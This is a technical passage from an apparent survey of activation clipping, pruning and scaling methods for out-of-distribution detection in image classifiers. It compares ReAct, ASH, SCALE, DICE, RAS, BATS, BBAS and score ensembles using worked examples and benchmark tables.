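ReAct's explanation does not predict this. If the problem were only that OOD inputs produce abnormally high activations, raising activations that are too low should do little good. Nor does the explanation predict that lowering activations would raise AUROC on all three ResNet-18s, where the largest OOD activations are already below the ID profile. High OOD peaks may add to the benefit on networks that have them, but they are not necessary for it.

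The results also suggest that ReAct's difficulty on CIFAR-10 comes from its fixed limit. ReAct reduced that network's AUROC by 0.69 points, while lowering activations rank by rank increased it by 1.53. Unlike a fixed limit, lowering activations by rank preserves the order of the large ones and generally keeps their values distinct.

Shifting activations upward can also hurt detection. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, full RAS reduced AUROC by 2.97 points on SVHN and 1.95 points on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The mean score for SVHN rose from 5.81 to 6.81, while the ID mean fell from 9.09 to 8.67. These OOD images probably activate the network weakly overall, which helps distinguish them from ID images, but RAS removes this difference by giving every input the same total activation. On this network, it is better to shift activations only downward.

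### Pruning and scaling: ASH and SCALE

Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, took nearly the opposite approach to ReAct. Their method, ASH, keeps an input's largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The cut-off is the p-th percentile of that input's own activations, so ASH needs no training images. It has three versions:

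- ASH-P leaves the remaining activations as they are.
- ASH-B gives each remaining activation the same value, the original total divided by the number that remain.
- ASH-S multiplies the remaining activations by exp(Q/Qₚ), where Q is the total before pruning and Qₚ the total after it.

With p = 60, ASH keeps only 3.5 and 0.9 from the five-unit input above. ASH-B changes both to 2.5. ASH-S multiplies them by exp(Q/Qₚ) = exp(5.0/4.4) ≈ 3.12, which gives 10.9 and 2.8.

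On the ImageNet ResNet-50, ASH-P lowered average FPR95 from 58.41% to 50.32%. ASH-B and ASH-S lowered it to 22.73% and 22.80%, almost 9 points below ReAct. Pruning alone, as in ASH-P, accounts for less than a quarter of that reduction from 58.41%. ASH-S lowered FPR95 on Textures to 11.93%, far below ReAct, but was about 4 points worse than ReAct on SUN and 6 points worse on Places.

Xu, Chen and colleagues concluded that the benefit comes from the multiplier. Their method, SCALE, omits the pruning and multiplies every activation by exp(Q/Qₚ). The multiplier is larger when an input's activation is spread evenly over many units. An input with activations of 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 has the same total as the five-unit example, but its two largest activations sum to only 2.3, so its multiplier is exp(2.17), or 8.79, compared with 3.12 for the peaked input. Kim and colleagues connect this to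 the observation behind ReAct, that an OOD input's activation is concentrated in a few units. SCALE gives inputs with such peaks a smaller multiplier instead of clipping the peaks as ReAct does.

SCALE is guaranteed to keep the predicted label only if the final layer's constants b are equal, because the multiplier does not apply to them. However, Xu, Chen and colleagues measured no change in the ResNet-50's accuracy of 76.18%. On the harder near-OOD sets in OpenOOD v1.5, SCALE had an AUROC of 81.36%, compared with 79.63% for ASH-S, 77.38% for ReAct and 75.89% for the plain energy score. The researchers used p = 85, and AUROC fell at higher percentiles, where few activations remain to determine the multiplier.

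### When scaling should help

SCALE works if the multiplier tends to be larger for ID inputs. Xu, Chen and colleagues proved that this follows, for some range of percentiles, from a condition on the activations before ReLU. They assume that these are normally distributed, with a higher ratio of mean to standard deviation for ID inputs than for OOD inputs:

μ_ID / σ_ID > μ_OOD / σ_OOD

Suppose the ratio is 1 for an ID input and 0 for an OOD input. ReLU sets about 16% of the ID input's activations to zero and half of the OOD input's. The top 15% of units then hold 35% of the ID input's total activation and 58% of the OOD input's. With p = 85, the multipliers are about 16.9 for the ID input and 5.5 for the OOD input.

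The same condition implies that pruning worsens detection, because small activations make up a larger share of an ID input's total, so removing them lowers ID scores by a larger proportion. The evidence for this is mixed. Xu, Chen and colleagues found that AUROC fell steadily as they pruned more, but Djurisic and colleagues found that ASH-P raised the ResNet-50's average AUROC from 86.17% to 89.04% on the usual test sets.

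Guglielmo and Masana checked the condition on the four standard OpenOOD set-ups and found that it failed in three. In those three, the multiplier was larger for OOD inputs at most percentiles, so in theory pruning should work better than scaling. Yet at its best percentile, SCALE improved on the plain energy score for ImageNet, ImageNet-200 and CIFAR-100, so it must have helped in at least two set-ups where the condition failed. But on CIFAR-10, it raised FPR95 from 48.24% to 71.77%.

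Before using SCALE, one can compute Q/Qₚ for held-out ID images and a few OOD sets. If the ID values are not clearly larger at the intended percentile, SCALE is a risky choice. The check is meaningful only for networks whose penultimate activations are never negative, because Q/Qₚ can otherwise take almost any value.

### DICE: removing weights instead of activations

*DICE* (Sun and Li, 2021) changes the final layer's weights and leaves the activations unchanged. It multiplies each weight by its unit's average activation on ID data to estimate the weight's typical contribution to the class's logit, then keeps the weights with the largest contributions and sets the rest to zero. The same weights are zero for every input, whereas ASH chooses which activations to remove separately for each input.

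Sun and Li argue that OOD inputs activate many units that normally contribute little, and that these units add noise to the logits. Removing these units' weights makes OOD scores vary less. On CIFAR-100, removing just 10% of the weights greatly improved detection.

On the ImageNet ResNet-50, DICE had an average FPR95 of 34.75%, slightly worse than ReAct's 31.43%. Using both gave 27.25%. As with VRA, the benefit came mainly from Textures, where adding DICE to ReAct lowered FPR95 from 47.30% to 28.07%. On SUN and Places, the combination was 1 to 3 points worse than ReAct alone. DICE did better than ReAct on the CIFAR-100 DenseNet-101, with an FPR95 of 49.72% against 62.27%. In Guglielmo and Masana's tests on OpenOOD, however, DICE had a lower AUROC than the plain energy score on all four ResNets.

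### Scaling methods from 2026

Hassan and colleagues combine scaling with clipping in Catalyst. They take one statistic from each channel's grid of values before pooling, which can be the mean, the standard deviation or the maximum. They clip each statistic at a limit c, add up the results over all channels, and multiply the score by the sum:

Catalyst score = [min(s₁, c) + … + min(sₙ, c)] × energy score

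where sᵢ is the statistic for channel i. The energy score can come from clipped activations, so Catalyst can be added to ReAct. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, average FPR95 was 30.77% with ReAct, 21.89% with SCALE and 17.02% with ReAct and Catalyst together. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, adding Catalyst to ReAct lowered it from 57.76% to 34.66%. The paper's headline reduction of 22.25% on ImageNet is relative to SCALE, and amounts to 4.87 percentage points.

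Hassan and colleagues justify Catalyst by arguing that pooling discards useful information. But the version that did best on ResNet-50 uses the channel means, which pooling keeps, so its gain must come from multiplying the score by the total clipped activation. On the CIFAR networks the channel maximum worked best, so information from before pooling does seem to help there. Gains were small when the OOD images resembled the training data, as with CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Anyone using Catalyst should also check that energy scores are positive, since multiplying a negative score by a larger number lowers it.

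Kim and colleagues modify SCALE's multiplier in two ways. They compute Q and Qₚ from absolute values, which matters only for networks with negative activations. They also subtract a penalty, called anti-coherence, for evidence against the predicted class:

multiplier = exp(Q/Qₚ − κA)

A is the negative share of the contributions to the largest logit, measured by absolute value, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. If positive contributions add up to 4 and negative ones to −1, A is 0.2, and with κ = 3 the penalty reduces the multiplier by 45%. Kim and colleagues found that A tends to be higher for OOD inputs.

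They compared this method with several others on OpenOOD v1.5, tuning each method on validation images that included OOD examples. AdaSCALE-L, also from 2026, sets SCALE's percentile for each input by perturbing the image slightly and measuring how the activations shift. Each table cell gives the average FPR95 and AUROC as percentages.

| Method | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 |
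|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score alone | 64.91 / 83.71 | 40.38 / 89.64 | 78.91 / 79.48 |
| ReAct | 50.72 / 86.92 | 43.44 / 89.32 | 78.93 / 79.56 |
| VRA | 46.53 / 87.69 | 43.36 / 89.39 | 78.29 / 79.92 |
| LAPS | 52.15 / 86.34 | 41.96 / 89.99 | 79.45 / 79.40 |
| ASH-S | 40.20 / 89.53 | 45.04 / 85.23 | 75.46 / 80.87 |
| SCALE | 38.97 / 90.24 | 44.13 / 86.21 | 76.17 / 80.64 |
| AdaSCALE-L | 42.79 / 89.81 | 46.57 / 83.08 | 73.37 / 81.64 |
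| Anti-coherence | 38.65 / 90.65 | 40.68 / 91.62 | 79.77 / 79.38 |

### Choosing a method

For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, scaling is a better starting point than clipping. SCALE beat ReAct on all five OOD sets in this comparison, including the two near-OOD sets, and it doesn't change the predicted labels. The penalty for anti-coherence improves detection only slightly on this network. Catalyst with ReAct may do even better, but Kim and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it requires a pooling layer.

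On CIFAR-10, no method had a lower FPR95 than the plain energy score, and SCALE and ASH-S reduced AUROC by more than 3 points. For ReAct, tuning on the validation images selected the 99th percentile, the weakest clip that Kim and colleagues tried. If tuning keeps weakening the clip, the network probably doesn't need clipping. Anti-coherence is worth trying on such a network because it raised AUROC by about 2 points with almost no increase in FPR95. On CIFAR-100 it was no better than the plain energy score, while the other scaling methods gave modest gains.

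RAS is a good choice when no OOD images are available for tuning. In Guglielmo and Masana's tests, it did worse than SCALE on the ImageNet ResNet-50, with an FPR95 of 40.92% against 34.02%, but better on the other three networks. ReAct remains useful as a simple baseline and as a component, since combining it with either DICE or Catalyst lowered its average FPR95 on ImageNet.

The final table lists the data each method needs to compute its function, excluding the images used to tune its settings. Even methods marked "none" need held-out ID images to set the detection threshold, so in practice they often differ little from those marked "ID images". The number of settings matters more, because each one may be tuned to suit the validation images but not the inputs the system later receives.

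| Method | Data needed | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | ID images | 1: percentile |
| BATS | None, if the network has suitable BN layers | 1: interval width |
| VRA | ID images | 2: lower and upper percentiles |
| VRA+ | ID images | 3: as VRA, plus the added constant |
| LAPS | ID images | 3: λ, m and n |
| TSRE | ID images with class labels | At least 4, including ω and the activity percentile |
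| RAS | ID images | 0 |
| ASH | None | 1: percentile |
| SCALE | None | 1: percentile |
| DICE | ID images | 1: share of weights removed |
| Catalyst | None | 2: statistic and clip limit |
| AdaSCALE | ID images, and a gradient for each new input | 6, of which Kim and colleagues tuned 1 |
| Anti-coherence | None | 2: percentile and κ |

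## Choosing the score that is computed after clipping

Clipping returns a changed vector of activations, but a detection threshold applies to a single number, so the detector still needs to compute a score. Rakotoarivony (2025), in *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, notes that researchers usually pair clipping methods with a simple score such as energy. With BATS on the ImageNet ResNet-50, average FPR95 ranged from 21.53% to 52.79% depending on the score.

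### One clip, two scores

Suppose a layer has three units and the classifier has two classes, A and B. The weights are (1, 0.5, 0) for A and (0, 0.5, 1) for B, and both constants are zero. The first unit contributes only to A's logit, the third only to B's, and the second equally to both. The clip limit is c = 2. Arrows show the change from unclipped to clipped values.

| Input | Activations | Logits (A, B) | Energy score | Softmax score |
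|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | (2, 2, 0) | (3, 1), unchanged | 3.13 → 3.13 | 0.88 → 0.88 |
| OOD, spike in the shared unit | (0.5, 6, 0.2) | (3.5, 3.2) → (1.5, 1.2) | 4.05 → 2.05 | 0.57 → 0.57 |
| OOD, spike in the unit for A | (6, 0.5, 0.2) | (6.25, 0.45) → (2.25, 0.45) | 6.25 → 2.40 | 0.997 → 0.86 |

Without clipping, both OOD inputs have a higher energy score than the ID input. With clipping, both have a lower one.

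Clipping the shared unit lowers both logits by 2, so their difference stays at 0.3 and the softmax score stays at 0.57. Clipping the unit for A reduces the difference from 5.8 to 1.8, which lowers the softmax score to just below that of the ID input.

A spike that feeds all classes equally doesn't change the softmax score, so removing it can't help. Even with the spike, the softmax score already ranked that input below the ID one. The energy score rises with both kinds of spike, so clipping can improve it more. In a real network most spikes feed the classes unequally, so we expect clipping to help both scores, but energy more.

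### Whether a larger drop in activations lowers the score

The derivation behind ReAct predicts that clipping lowers OOD activations more than ID activations on average. Sun and colleagues extend this to the logits. They write δ for the extra reduction in an OOD activation and assume that it is the same for every unit. Each logit is a weighted sum of activations, so

extra reduction in logit k = δ · (wₖ₁ + … + wₖₘ)

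where wₖᵢ is the weight from unit i to class k. If each class's weights have a positive sum, clipping lowers every OOD logit more than the corresponding ID logit. To guarantee positive sums, Sun and colleagues add a positive constant a to every weight. They treat this as harmless because it leaves the class probabilities unchanged.

Adding a to every final-layer weight raises every logit by the same amount, a times the input's total activation. This leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises the energy score by that amount. With a = 1, the ID input in the example has an energy score of 7.13 instead of 3.13, and the clipped input with the shared spike has 4.75 instead of 2.05. The argument therefore applies to a modified energy score, not the one ReAct uses. The added constant doesn't change the softmax score, but that score depends on the differences between logits, and we can infer little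 about those from a drop in every logit.

Without the constant, the conclusion can fail. If a class's weights sum to −0.5, the extra reduction raises its logit by 0.5δ. Assuming the same δ for all units also fits poorly with the pattern that motivated ReAct, in which a few units have high peaks. In that case, the change in each logit depends on the weights of those few units.

Sun and colleagues say that positive sums are sufficient but not necessary, and their main experiments don't impose them. They also report, without giving numbers, that adding the constant before clipping improved detection. Adding the constant is the same as adding a multiple of the total clipped activation to the energy score. Catalyst multiplies the energy score by a similar total and also improved detection, so the total may carry useful information of its own.

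Clipping subtracts W(h − h̄) from the logits, and computing this vector for each held-out input is more informative than comparing the weight sums. The entry for the class with the largest logit matters most, because the energy score is usually close to that logit. If this entry isn't larger for OOD inputs than for ID inputs, any benefit from clipping has to come from narrower score distributions.

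### ODIN, GradNorm and Mahalanobis distance

**ODIN** changes the softmax score in two ways. It first alters the image slightly in the direction that raises the largest probability, then divides the logits by a temperature T before applying softmax. When T is large,

max pₖ ≈ 1/K + (f_max − f̄) / (K · T)

where f_max is the largest logit and f̄ is the average logit. ODIN then ranks inputs by how far the largest logit is above the average, whereas the ordinary softmax score depends mainly on the closest rivals. Neither changes when a spike feeds all classes equally.

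**GradNorm** considers a training step that would push the classifier towards giving every class the same probability. The score is the total size of the gradients that this step would produce for the final layer's weights. The gradient for the weight from unit i to class k is (pₖ − 1/K) · hᵢ, so the sum of absolute values splits into two factors:

GradNorm = (|p₁ − 1/K| + … + |p_K − 1/K|) · (|h₁| + … + |hₘ|)

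The first factor is large when the classifier is confident, and the second is the total activation. In the example, the ID input scores 3.05. Clipping lowers the score of the OOD input with the shared spike from 1.00 to 0.40, and the score of the one with the spike for A from 6.66 to 1.93. A shared spike affects GradNorm through the total activation, even though it doesn't affect the probabilities.

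**The Mahalanobis score** ignores the logits and measures how far the activations are from the nearest class average:

Mahalanobis score = max over k of −(h − mₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − mₖ)

Here mₖ is the average activation vector of class k in training, and Σ is a covariance matrix shared by all classes. The inverse Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which activations usually vary a lot. A deviation of 2 adds 1 to the squared distance where the standard deviation is 2, but 16 where it is 0.5. The formula in Sun and colleagues' appendix lacks the inverse, which would swap these two contributions, but Guglielmo and Masana's version includes it.

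### How each pairing performed

Zhu and colleagues combined four scores with ReAct and BATS on two ImageNet networks. The table gives FPR95 in per cent, averaged over the four usual OOD sets.

| Score | ResNet-50, unclipped / ReAct / BATS | MobileNet-v2, unclipped / ReAct / BATS |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 63.18 / 58.19 / 52.79 | 74.84 / 74.53 / 63.20 |
| ODIN | 56.15 / 43.70 / 38.20 | 57.78 / 56.38 / 47.31 |
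| Energy | 58.16 / 32.22 / 27.11 | 60.00 / 46.70 / 41.09 |
| GradNorm | 40.08 / 26.84 / 21.53 | 41.84 / 34.15 / 29.28 |

The energy score gained the most from clipping. BATS lowered its FPR95 on the ResNet-50 by 31 points, compared with 10 for the softmax score. The difference in AUROC was much smaller, with a rise of 8.5 points for energy and 7.3 for softmax. Clipping improved the softmax score's overall ranking of inputs almost as much, but many OOD images still passed the 95% threshold. One likely reason is that some familiar images fall between two similar classes and keep the threshold low, with or without clipping.

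For MobileNet-v2 with the softmax score, ReAct lowered the average FPR95 by only 0.31 points. The improvement came entirely from Textures, where FPR95 fell from 75.12% to 69.93%. It rose on the other three sets, including from 63.09% to 65.42% on iNaturalist. With ODIN, ReAct also made detection worse on SUN and Places. BATS improved all four scores on this network by at least 10 points.

Sun and colleagues tested three scores with ReAct. Each cell gives the average FPR95 before and after clipping.

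| Score | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 66.95 → 58.28 | 56.71 → 53.81 | 80.72 → 75.45 |
| ODIN | 56.48 → 44.10 | 31.10 → 28.81 | 66.21 → 59.91 |
| Energy | 58.41 → 31.43 | 35.60 → 32.91 | 71.93 → 59.61 |

The ReAct paper recommends the energy score, partly because it has no settings to tune. On CIFAR-10, ODIN had a lower FPR95 than energy both without and with ReAct, but energy had a slightly higher AUROC with ReAct (94.27% against 94.04%).

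The best score without clipping may not be the best with it, so scores for a clipped network should be compared with the clip in place. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, ODIN was about 2 points better than energy without clipping in both sets of experiments, but at least 11 points worse with clipping. The ranking also reversed when Guglielmo and Masana paired RAS with the GEN score, which measures how far the largest class probabilities are from 0 and 1. Without RAS, GEN had a lower FPR95 than energy on ImageNet (47.49% against 50.46%), but with RAS it had a higher one (42.80% against 40.92%).

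### When to use GradNorm

GradNorm gave the best results on both ImageNet networks. Zhu and colleagues note that it takes more computation than the energy score because it needs gradients. But for the final layer, the formula above gives the GradNorm score directly from the activations and probabilities, without a backward pass.

The stronger reason for caution is that GradNorm did badly on small images. Without clipping, its average AUROC for a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10 was 58.76%, compared with 91.15% for energy, and it was worse than chance on three of the four OOD sets. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, its FPR95 was 55.02%, compared with 37.01% for energy. Zhu and colleagues don't report GradNorm with clipping on CIFAR, so it is unclear how much these results would improve with clipping.

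GradNorm's advantage also disappeared on a ViT. With clipping limits estimated from 1,500 training images, GradNorm had an FPR95 of 25.27% and energy had 25.31%. On adversarially trained ResNet-50s, the strength of the adversarial training greatly affected GradNorm but had little effect on the other scores.

The energy score is therefore the safer default. GradNorm is worth trying on a convolutional network with many classes, after checking that ID images have a higher total activation than the OOD images available for tuning.

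### Scores that measure distance

Clipping an activation brings it closer to the usual range, which can remove the evidence that a distance score relies on. Suppose a unit's activation averages 1 for some class and an OOD image raises it to 6. Clipping at 2 reduces the deviation from 5 to 1.

Rakotoarivony paired eight scores with ReAct, VRA and SCALE on ImageNet, and only the Mahalanobis score did not benefit. Rakotoarivony argues that this is because altering the activations degrades the distances. Sun and colleagues also call this score less compatible with ReAct, because it doesn't use the model's output.

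RAS, however, improved the Mahalanobis score in every test that Guglielmo and Masana ran. FPR95 fell from 69.5% to 41.0% for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and from 79.5% to 50.0% for one trained on CIFAR-100, but only from 49.5% to 48.9% for the ImageNet ResNet-50. Some of the gain may come from the fact that RAS gives all activation vectors the same length. Rescaling the vectors to a common length, with no other change, achieved most of the improvement on CIFAR-10, lowering FPR95 to 46.2%, but lowered it only to 72.9% on CIFAR-100 and raised it to 52.0% on ImageNet. Changing the activations can thus help a distance score, though the evidence comes from RAS and not from clipping at a fixed limit.

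A Mahalanobis score computed after clipping should use class averages and a covariance estimated from clipped training activations. Otherwise, if a class averages 2.5 in some unit and the limit is 2, every image of that class will be at least 0.5 below the class average in that unit after clipping.

ViM combines the two kinds of evidence by subtracting a penalty from the energy score. The penalty is proportional to the size of the part of the activation vector that lies outside the main directions in which ID activations vary. Guglielmo and Masana write that RAS gives a consistent improvement regardless of the score, but their own results for ViM on ImageNet got worse, with FPR95 rising from 43.04% to 45.13% and AUROC falling from 84.29% to 82.47%. On the other three ID datasets, both metrics changed by less than 1.3 points for ViM. They also had to set up ViM with evaluation data because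 they lacked some of the training data, which makes its results less reliable than those for energy and GEN.

### Scoring how far activations leave their usual range

Clipping discards the amount by which an activation exceeds its limit. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, use that amount as the score. Their method, BBAS, works as follows:

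1. **Choose the values to monitor.** These are the penultimate activations and, for each channel of one or two late convolutional layers, the minimum, the maximum and the share of positions with a positive value. BBAS divides each vector of activations, minima or maxima by its length, so that the relative pattern counts and the overall strength does not.
2. **Group the training images.** Within each class, BBAS clusters images that activate the channels in similar proportions.
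3. **Record the limits.** For each cluster, it stores the lowest and highest value of everything it monitors. These limits form a "bounding box".
4. **Score a new input.** BBAS either counts the values outside the box or adds up how far outside they are. It takes the smallest result among the clusters of the predicted class.

An aggregated version averages this result over all classes, weighting each class by the probability the classifier assigns to it. In all versions a higher number means a less familiar input, so the sign needs reversing to match the other scores.

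A score of this kind has to use unclipped activations. The three units in the example might have ranges of 0 to 2.2, 0 to 2.5 and 0 to 1. Without the division by length, the OOD input (0.5, 6, 0.2) then has one value outside its range, by 3.5. Clipping at 2 brings that value inside its range, so the score can no longer distinguish this input from the ID input. A system can still use both approaches by computing the box score from the original activations and the energy score from the clipped ones.

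Yahiaoui and colleagues compared BBAS with other methods on OpenOOD but left ReAct out of their main tables, so the closest comparison is with SCALE. The table gives average AUROC in per cent for SCALE and for the aggregated count. The models are ResNet-18s for the first three ID datasets and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

| ID data | Far-OOD, BBAS / SCALE | Near-OOD, BBAS / SCALE |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.50 / 86.39 | 90.74 / 84.84 |
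| CIFAR-100 | 88.65 / 81.42 | 79.96 / 80.99 |
| ImageNet-200 | 94.83 / 93.98 | 83.58 / 84.84 |
| ImageNet | 95.11 / 96.53 | 78.60 / 81.36 |

BBAS was far better than SCALE on CIFAR-10, where scaling and clipping both do poorly, but SCALE was better on ImageNet. Part of BBAS's advantage comes from using convolutional layers as well as the penultimate layer. On CIFAR-100, adding the convolutional layers raised the unaggregated count's far-OOD AUROC from 83.48% to 88.03%, though it lowered the near-OOD AUROC from 79.62% to 77.45%.

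Aggregation matters most when there are many classes. On ImageNet, it lowered the far-OOD FPR95 of the count from 34.81% to 22.39%. BBAS also needed no OOD images for tuning, because Yahiaoui and colleagues found that its settings had little effect. However, BBAS has to store a box for each cluster, whereas ReAct stores one number. The number of clusters in a class is the square root of its number of training images, so a class with 1,300 images has 36 boxes, and ImageNet has about 36,000.

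### Combining several scores

Different scores fail on different images. On BiT, a large ResNet variant trained on ImageNet, ViM had an FPR95 of 4.63% on Textures but 67.94% on Places. Rakotoarivony's Multi-Method Ensemble (MME) multiplies several scores so that one can make up for another's failure:

MME = exp(SCALE − ViM) · fDBD · PCA · NME⁺ · CO⁺

SCALE is the score computed from scaled activations. The ViM term has a minus sign because it is higher here for OOD inputs. fDBD measures the distance to the boundaries between classes, and PCA uses the error left after rebuilding the activations from their main directions of variation. MME computes ViM, fDBD and PCA from activations that VRA has clipped. NME⁺ uses the distance to each class average and takes unclipped activations because the results with the Mahalanobis score were poor.

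CO⁺ doubles the score when the classifier's predicted label matches the label of the nearest class average. On BiT, the two labels matched for 74% of ImageNet images but only 32% to 52% of OOD images, depending on the dataset.

MME's average FPR95 on BiT was 27.57%, compared with 33.19% for ASH-S, the best single method. On a ViT, MME beat the best single method, VRA, by only one point (26.14% against 27.14%), and VRA did better on three of the four OOD sets. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, MME reached 28.96%, more than 9 points below ViM. VRA's and ReAct's results on BiT are identical, so either VRA ran with its lower limit at zero, which makes it the same as ReAct, or one set of figures is a copying error.

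Rakotoarivony also gives a proof that a product of scores separates ID from OOD inputs at least as well as the best score in the product. The proof measures separation as the difference between the mean ID score and the mean OOD score. It assumes that the covariance between two scores is at least as high on ID inputs as on OOD inputs. The full version, in the appendix of *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also rescales the scores so that their mean on OOD inputs is at least 1.

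As with ReAct, a larger difference between means does not guarantee better detection. Suppose the first score averages 2 on ID inputs and 1 on OOD inputs, and the second is random noise that averages 3 on both. The noise satisfies every assumption of the proof. The product averages 6 and 3, so the difference between the means triples, but the noise makes individual ID and OOD inputs harder to tell apart. The proof is therefore not a reason to add a score to an ensemble. MME's test results support its particular combination, but anyone building another should check each added score on held-out data.

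### Setting the threshold again after clipping

As in the ReAct procedure, the detection threshold τ must be set using scores computed with the final clip. Suppose the classifier in the first example also receives the ID input (4, 1, 0). Its energy score is 4.52 without clipping and 2.63 with it. A threshold of 3, chosen from unclipped scores, would accept both ID inputs without clipping but flag this one after clipping. With clipping, a threshold of 2.5 accepts both ID inputs and flags both OOD inputs.

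An old threshold can also let through too many OOD inputs. When Guglielmo and Masana applied RAS to the ImageNet-200 network, the mean ID energy score fell only slightly, from 13.99 to 13.34, but the mean over the OOD sets rose from 8.51 to 9.73. A threshold of 9 would have been above the mean OOD score before RAS and below it afterwards.

A threshold τ chosen for one score can't be used with another, since the softmax score can't exceed 1 and the energy score has no such limit. Changing the clip limit, the interval width or the network's weights also requires a new τ. Benchmark results don't reveal a failure to update τ, because the code that computes FPR95 sets a new threshold for every method. In a deployed system, the first sign of an outdated τ may be a false-alarm rate far from the intended 5%.

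In the main text of the BATS paper, Zhu and colleagues flag an input as out-of-distribution when its score is at or below the threshold. Their appendix reverses the inequality, which would flag the most familiar inputs, so implementations should follow the main text.

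## Fitting the clip to the network's architecture

Most published results for clipping come from ResNets with batch normalisation (BN) and ReLU. In other networks, the final layer may receive negative values, there may be no BN layers whose statistics can set the clipping limits, and the right vector to clip may be harder to identify.

### Clipping early layers

Clipping activations after an early block of the ImageNet ResNet-50 made detection much worse with ReAct but barely changed it with BATS. The table shows the average FPR95, in per cent, for these results and for ReAct on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100.

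| Clipped blocks | ReAct, ImageNet | ReAct, CIFAR-100 | BATS, ImageNet | BATS interval width λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.41 | 71.93 | 58.16 | – |
| First | 84.83 | 90.86 | 59.08 | 5 |
| Second | 76.25 | 84.12 | 57.62 | 5 |
| Third | 63.87 | 73.40 | 53.84 | 2 |
| Fourth | 31.43 | 59.61 | 27.11 | 1 |
| First three | – | – | 53.39 | 5, 5, 2 |
| All four | – | – | 26.12 | 5, 5, 2, 1 |

Much of the difference probably comes from how strongly each method clips. Sun and colleagues give no separate limits for the early blocks, but if they used the 90th percentile there too, ReAct changed one value in ten. If BN outputs are normally distributed, BATS changes about one ID value in 1.7 million with λ = 5 and about one in 22 with λ = 2.

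A strong early clip also lowers the mean and spread of the inputs to later BN layers, which still normalise with statistics recorded from unclipped activations. This gives ID images the kind of mismatch that may cause the peaks for OOD images. A clip on the penultimate layer avoids this because only the final linear layer follows it.

The normal model can't fully explain the BATS results. The first block of a ResNet-50 outputs about 800,000 values per image, so under this model, clipping at λ = 5 should change only about one value in every two ID images. Yet clipping the first block raised FPR95 on iNaturalist from 46.65% to 49.72%, and clipping the second lowered it to 41.78%. Some values must lie outside the interval far more often than the model predicts.

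Clipping all four blocks instead of only the last improved results by 1.3 to 1.5 points on SUN, Places and Textures, but worsened them by 0.2 points on iNaturalist. These gains are small given that three more interval widths have to be chosen. Nobody has published ReAct results with similarly loose limits in early layers, so it is unclear whether BATS's separate limits for each channel also help there.

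The penultimate layer is the sensible place to start with Ranked Activation Shift (RAS). Guglielmo and Masana applied RAS to one layer at a time in three ResNet-18s, and only the CIFAR-10 network did noticeably better with a different layer, a BN layer inside the fourth block. Applying RAS to every residual block lowered FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 40.16% to 36.41%, but raised it slightly on the ImageNet ResNet-50, from 40.92% to 41.17%.

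### Clipping before a pooling layer

The clip's placement may also help explain ReAct's poor results on a VGG-13 and a ResNet-18 in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. That study clipped the feature map before the last max-pooling layer, at the 90th percentile of the ID validation activations.

Max pooling keeps the largest value in each small window of the map. Clipping before or after pooling gives the same result if the limit is the same, but a given percentile sets a different limit depending on whether it is computed before or after pooling. If the four values in a 2 × 2 window were independent, the largest would exceed the 90th percentile of single values with a probability of 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Neighbouring values are correlated, so the real share is lower, but a clip at that percentile still changes more than 10%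 of the values that reach the next layer.

The standard ResNet-18 has only one max-pooling layer, just after the first convolution. If the study used that design, it clipped very early features, where Sun and colleagues also found clipping harmful. In any network, the limit should come from activations recorded at the exact point where the clip is applied.

### GroupNorm and WeightNorm

ReAct doesn't need BN, because it takes its limit from measured activations. Sun and colleagues tested it on ImageNet networks with two other kinds of normalisation. GroupNorm splits the channels into groups and normalises each group by the mean and spread of its values for the current image. WeightNorm rescales the weights instead of the activations. The table gives FPR95 in per cent.

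| OOD set | GroupNorm, unclipped → ReAct | WeightNorm, unclipped → ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 65.38 → 39.45 | 40.71 → 19.73 |
| SUN | 65.11 → 51.57 | 48.07 → 31.39 |
| Places | 65.46 → 52.78 | 50.92 → 42.34 |
| Textures | 69.17 → 62.50 | 61.65 → 13.74 |
| Average | 66.28 → 51.58 | 50.34 → 26.80 |

Clipping raised average AUROC in networks that use GroupNorm or WeightNorm. Neither method uses means and spreads recorded in training, so clipping can help even where mismatched BN values can't be the cause of high activations. The average rose from 87.62% to 93.76% with WeightNorm, but only from 85.38% to 87.48% with GroupNorm. On Textures, AUROC with GroupNorm fell from 83.22% to 81.76%, although FPR95 improved.

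Textures gained the least with GroupNorm and by far the most with WeightNorm. A weak result on texture images with one network therefore does not reliably predict the result with another, even when both learned the same 1,000 classes.

### Estimating BATS limits without batch normalisation

BATS reads its limits from BN layers. For networks without them, Zhu and colleagues propose the Typical Feature Estimated Method (TFEM), which works on the penultimate activations:

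1. Run a sample of training images through the network.
2. Compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each unit's activation.
3. Clip each unit to the interval from μ − λσ to μ + λσ, then compute the score.

The test used 1,500 ImageNet training images and λ = 1. One of the two networks was ViT-B/16, a transformer pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K dataset. The table gives average FPR95 in per cent over the four usual OOD sets, with BATS for comparison.

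| Score | ViT-B/16, unclipped → TFEM | ResNet-50, unclipped → TFEM | ResNet-50, BATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 45.77 → 32.96 | 63.18 → 58.51 | 52.79 |
| ODIN | 38.09 → 32.58 | 56.15 → 45.04 | 38.20 |
| Energy | 32.22 → 25.31 | 58.16 → 38.97 | 27.11 |
| GradNorm | 33.00 → 25.27 | 40.08 → 25.91 | 21.53 |

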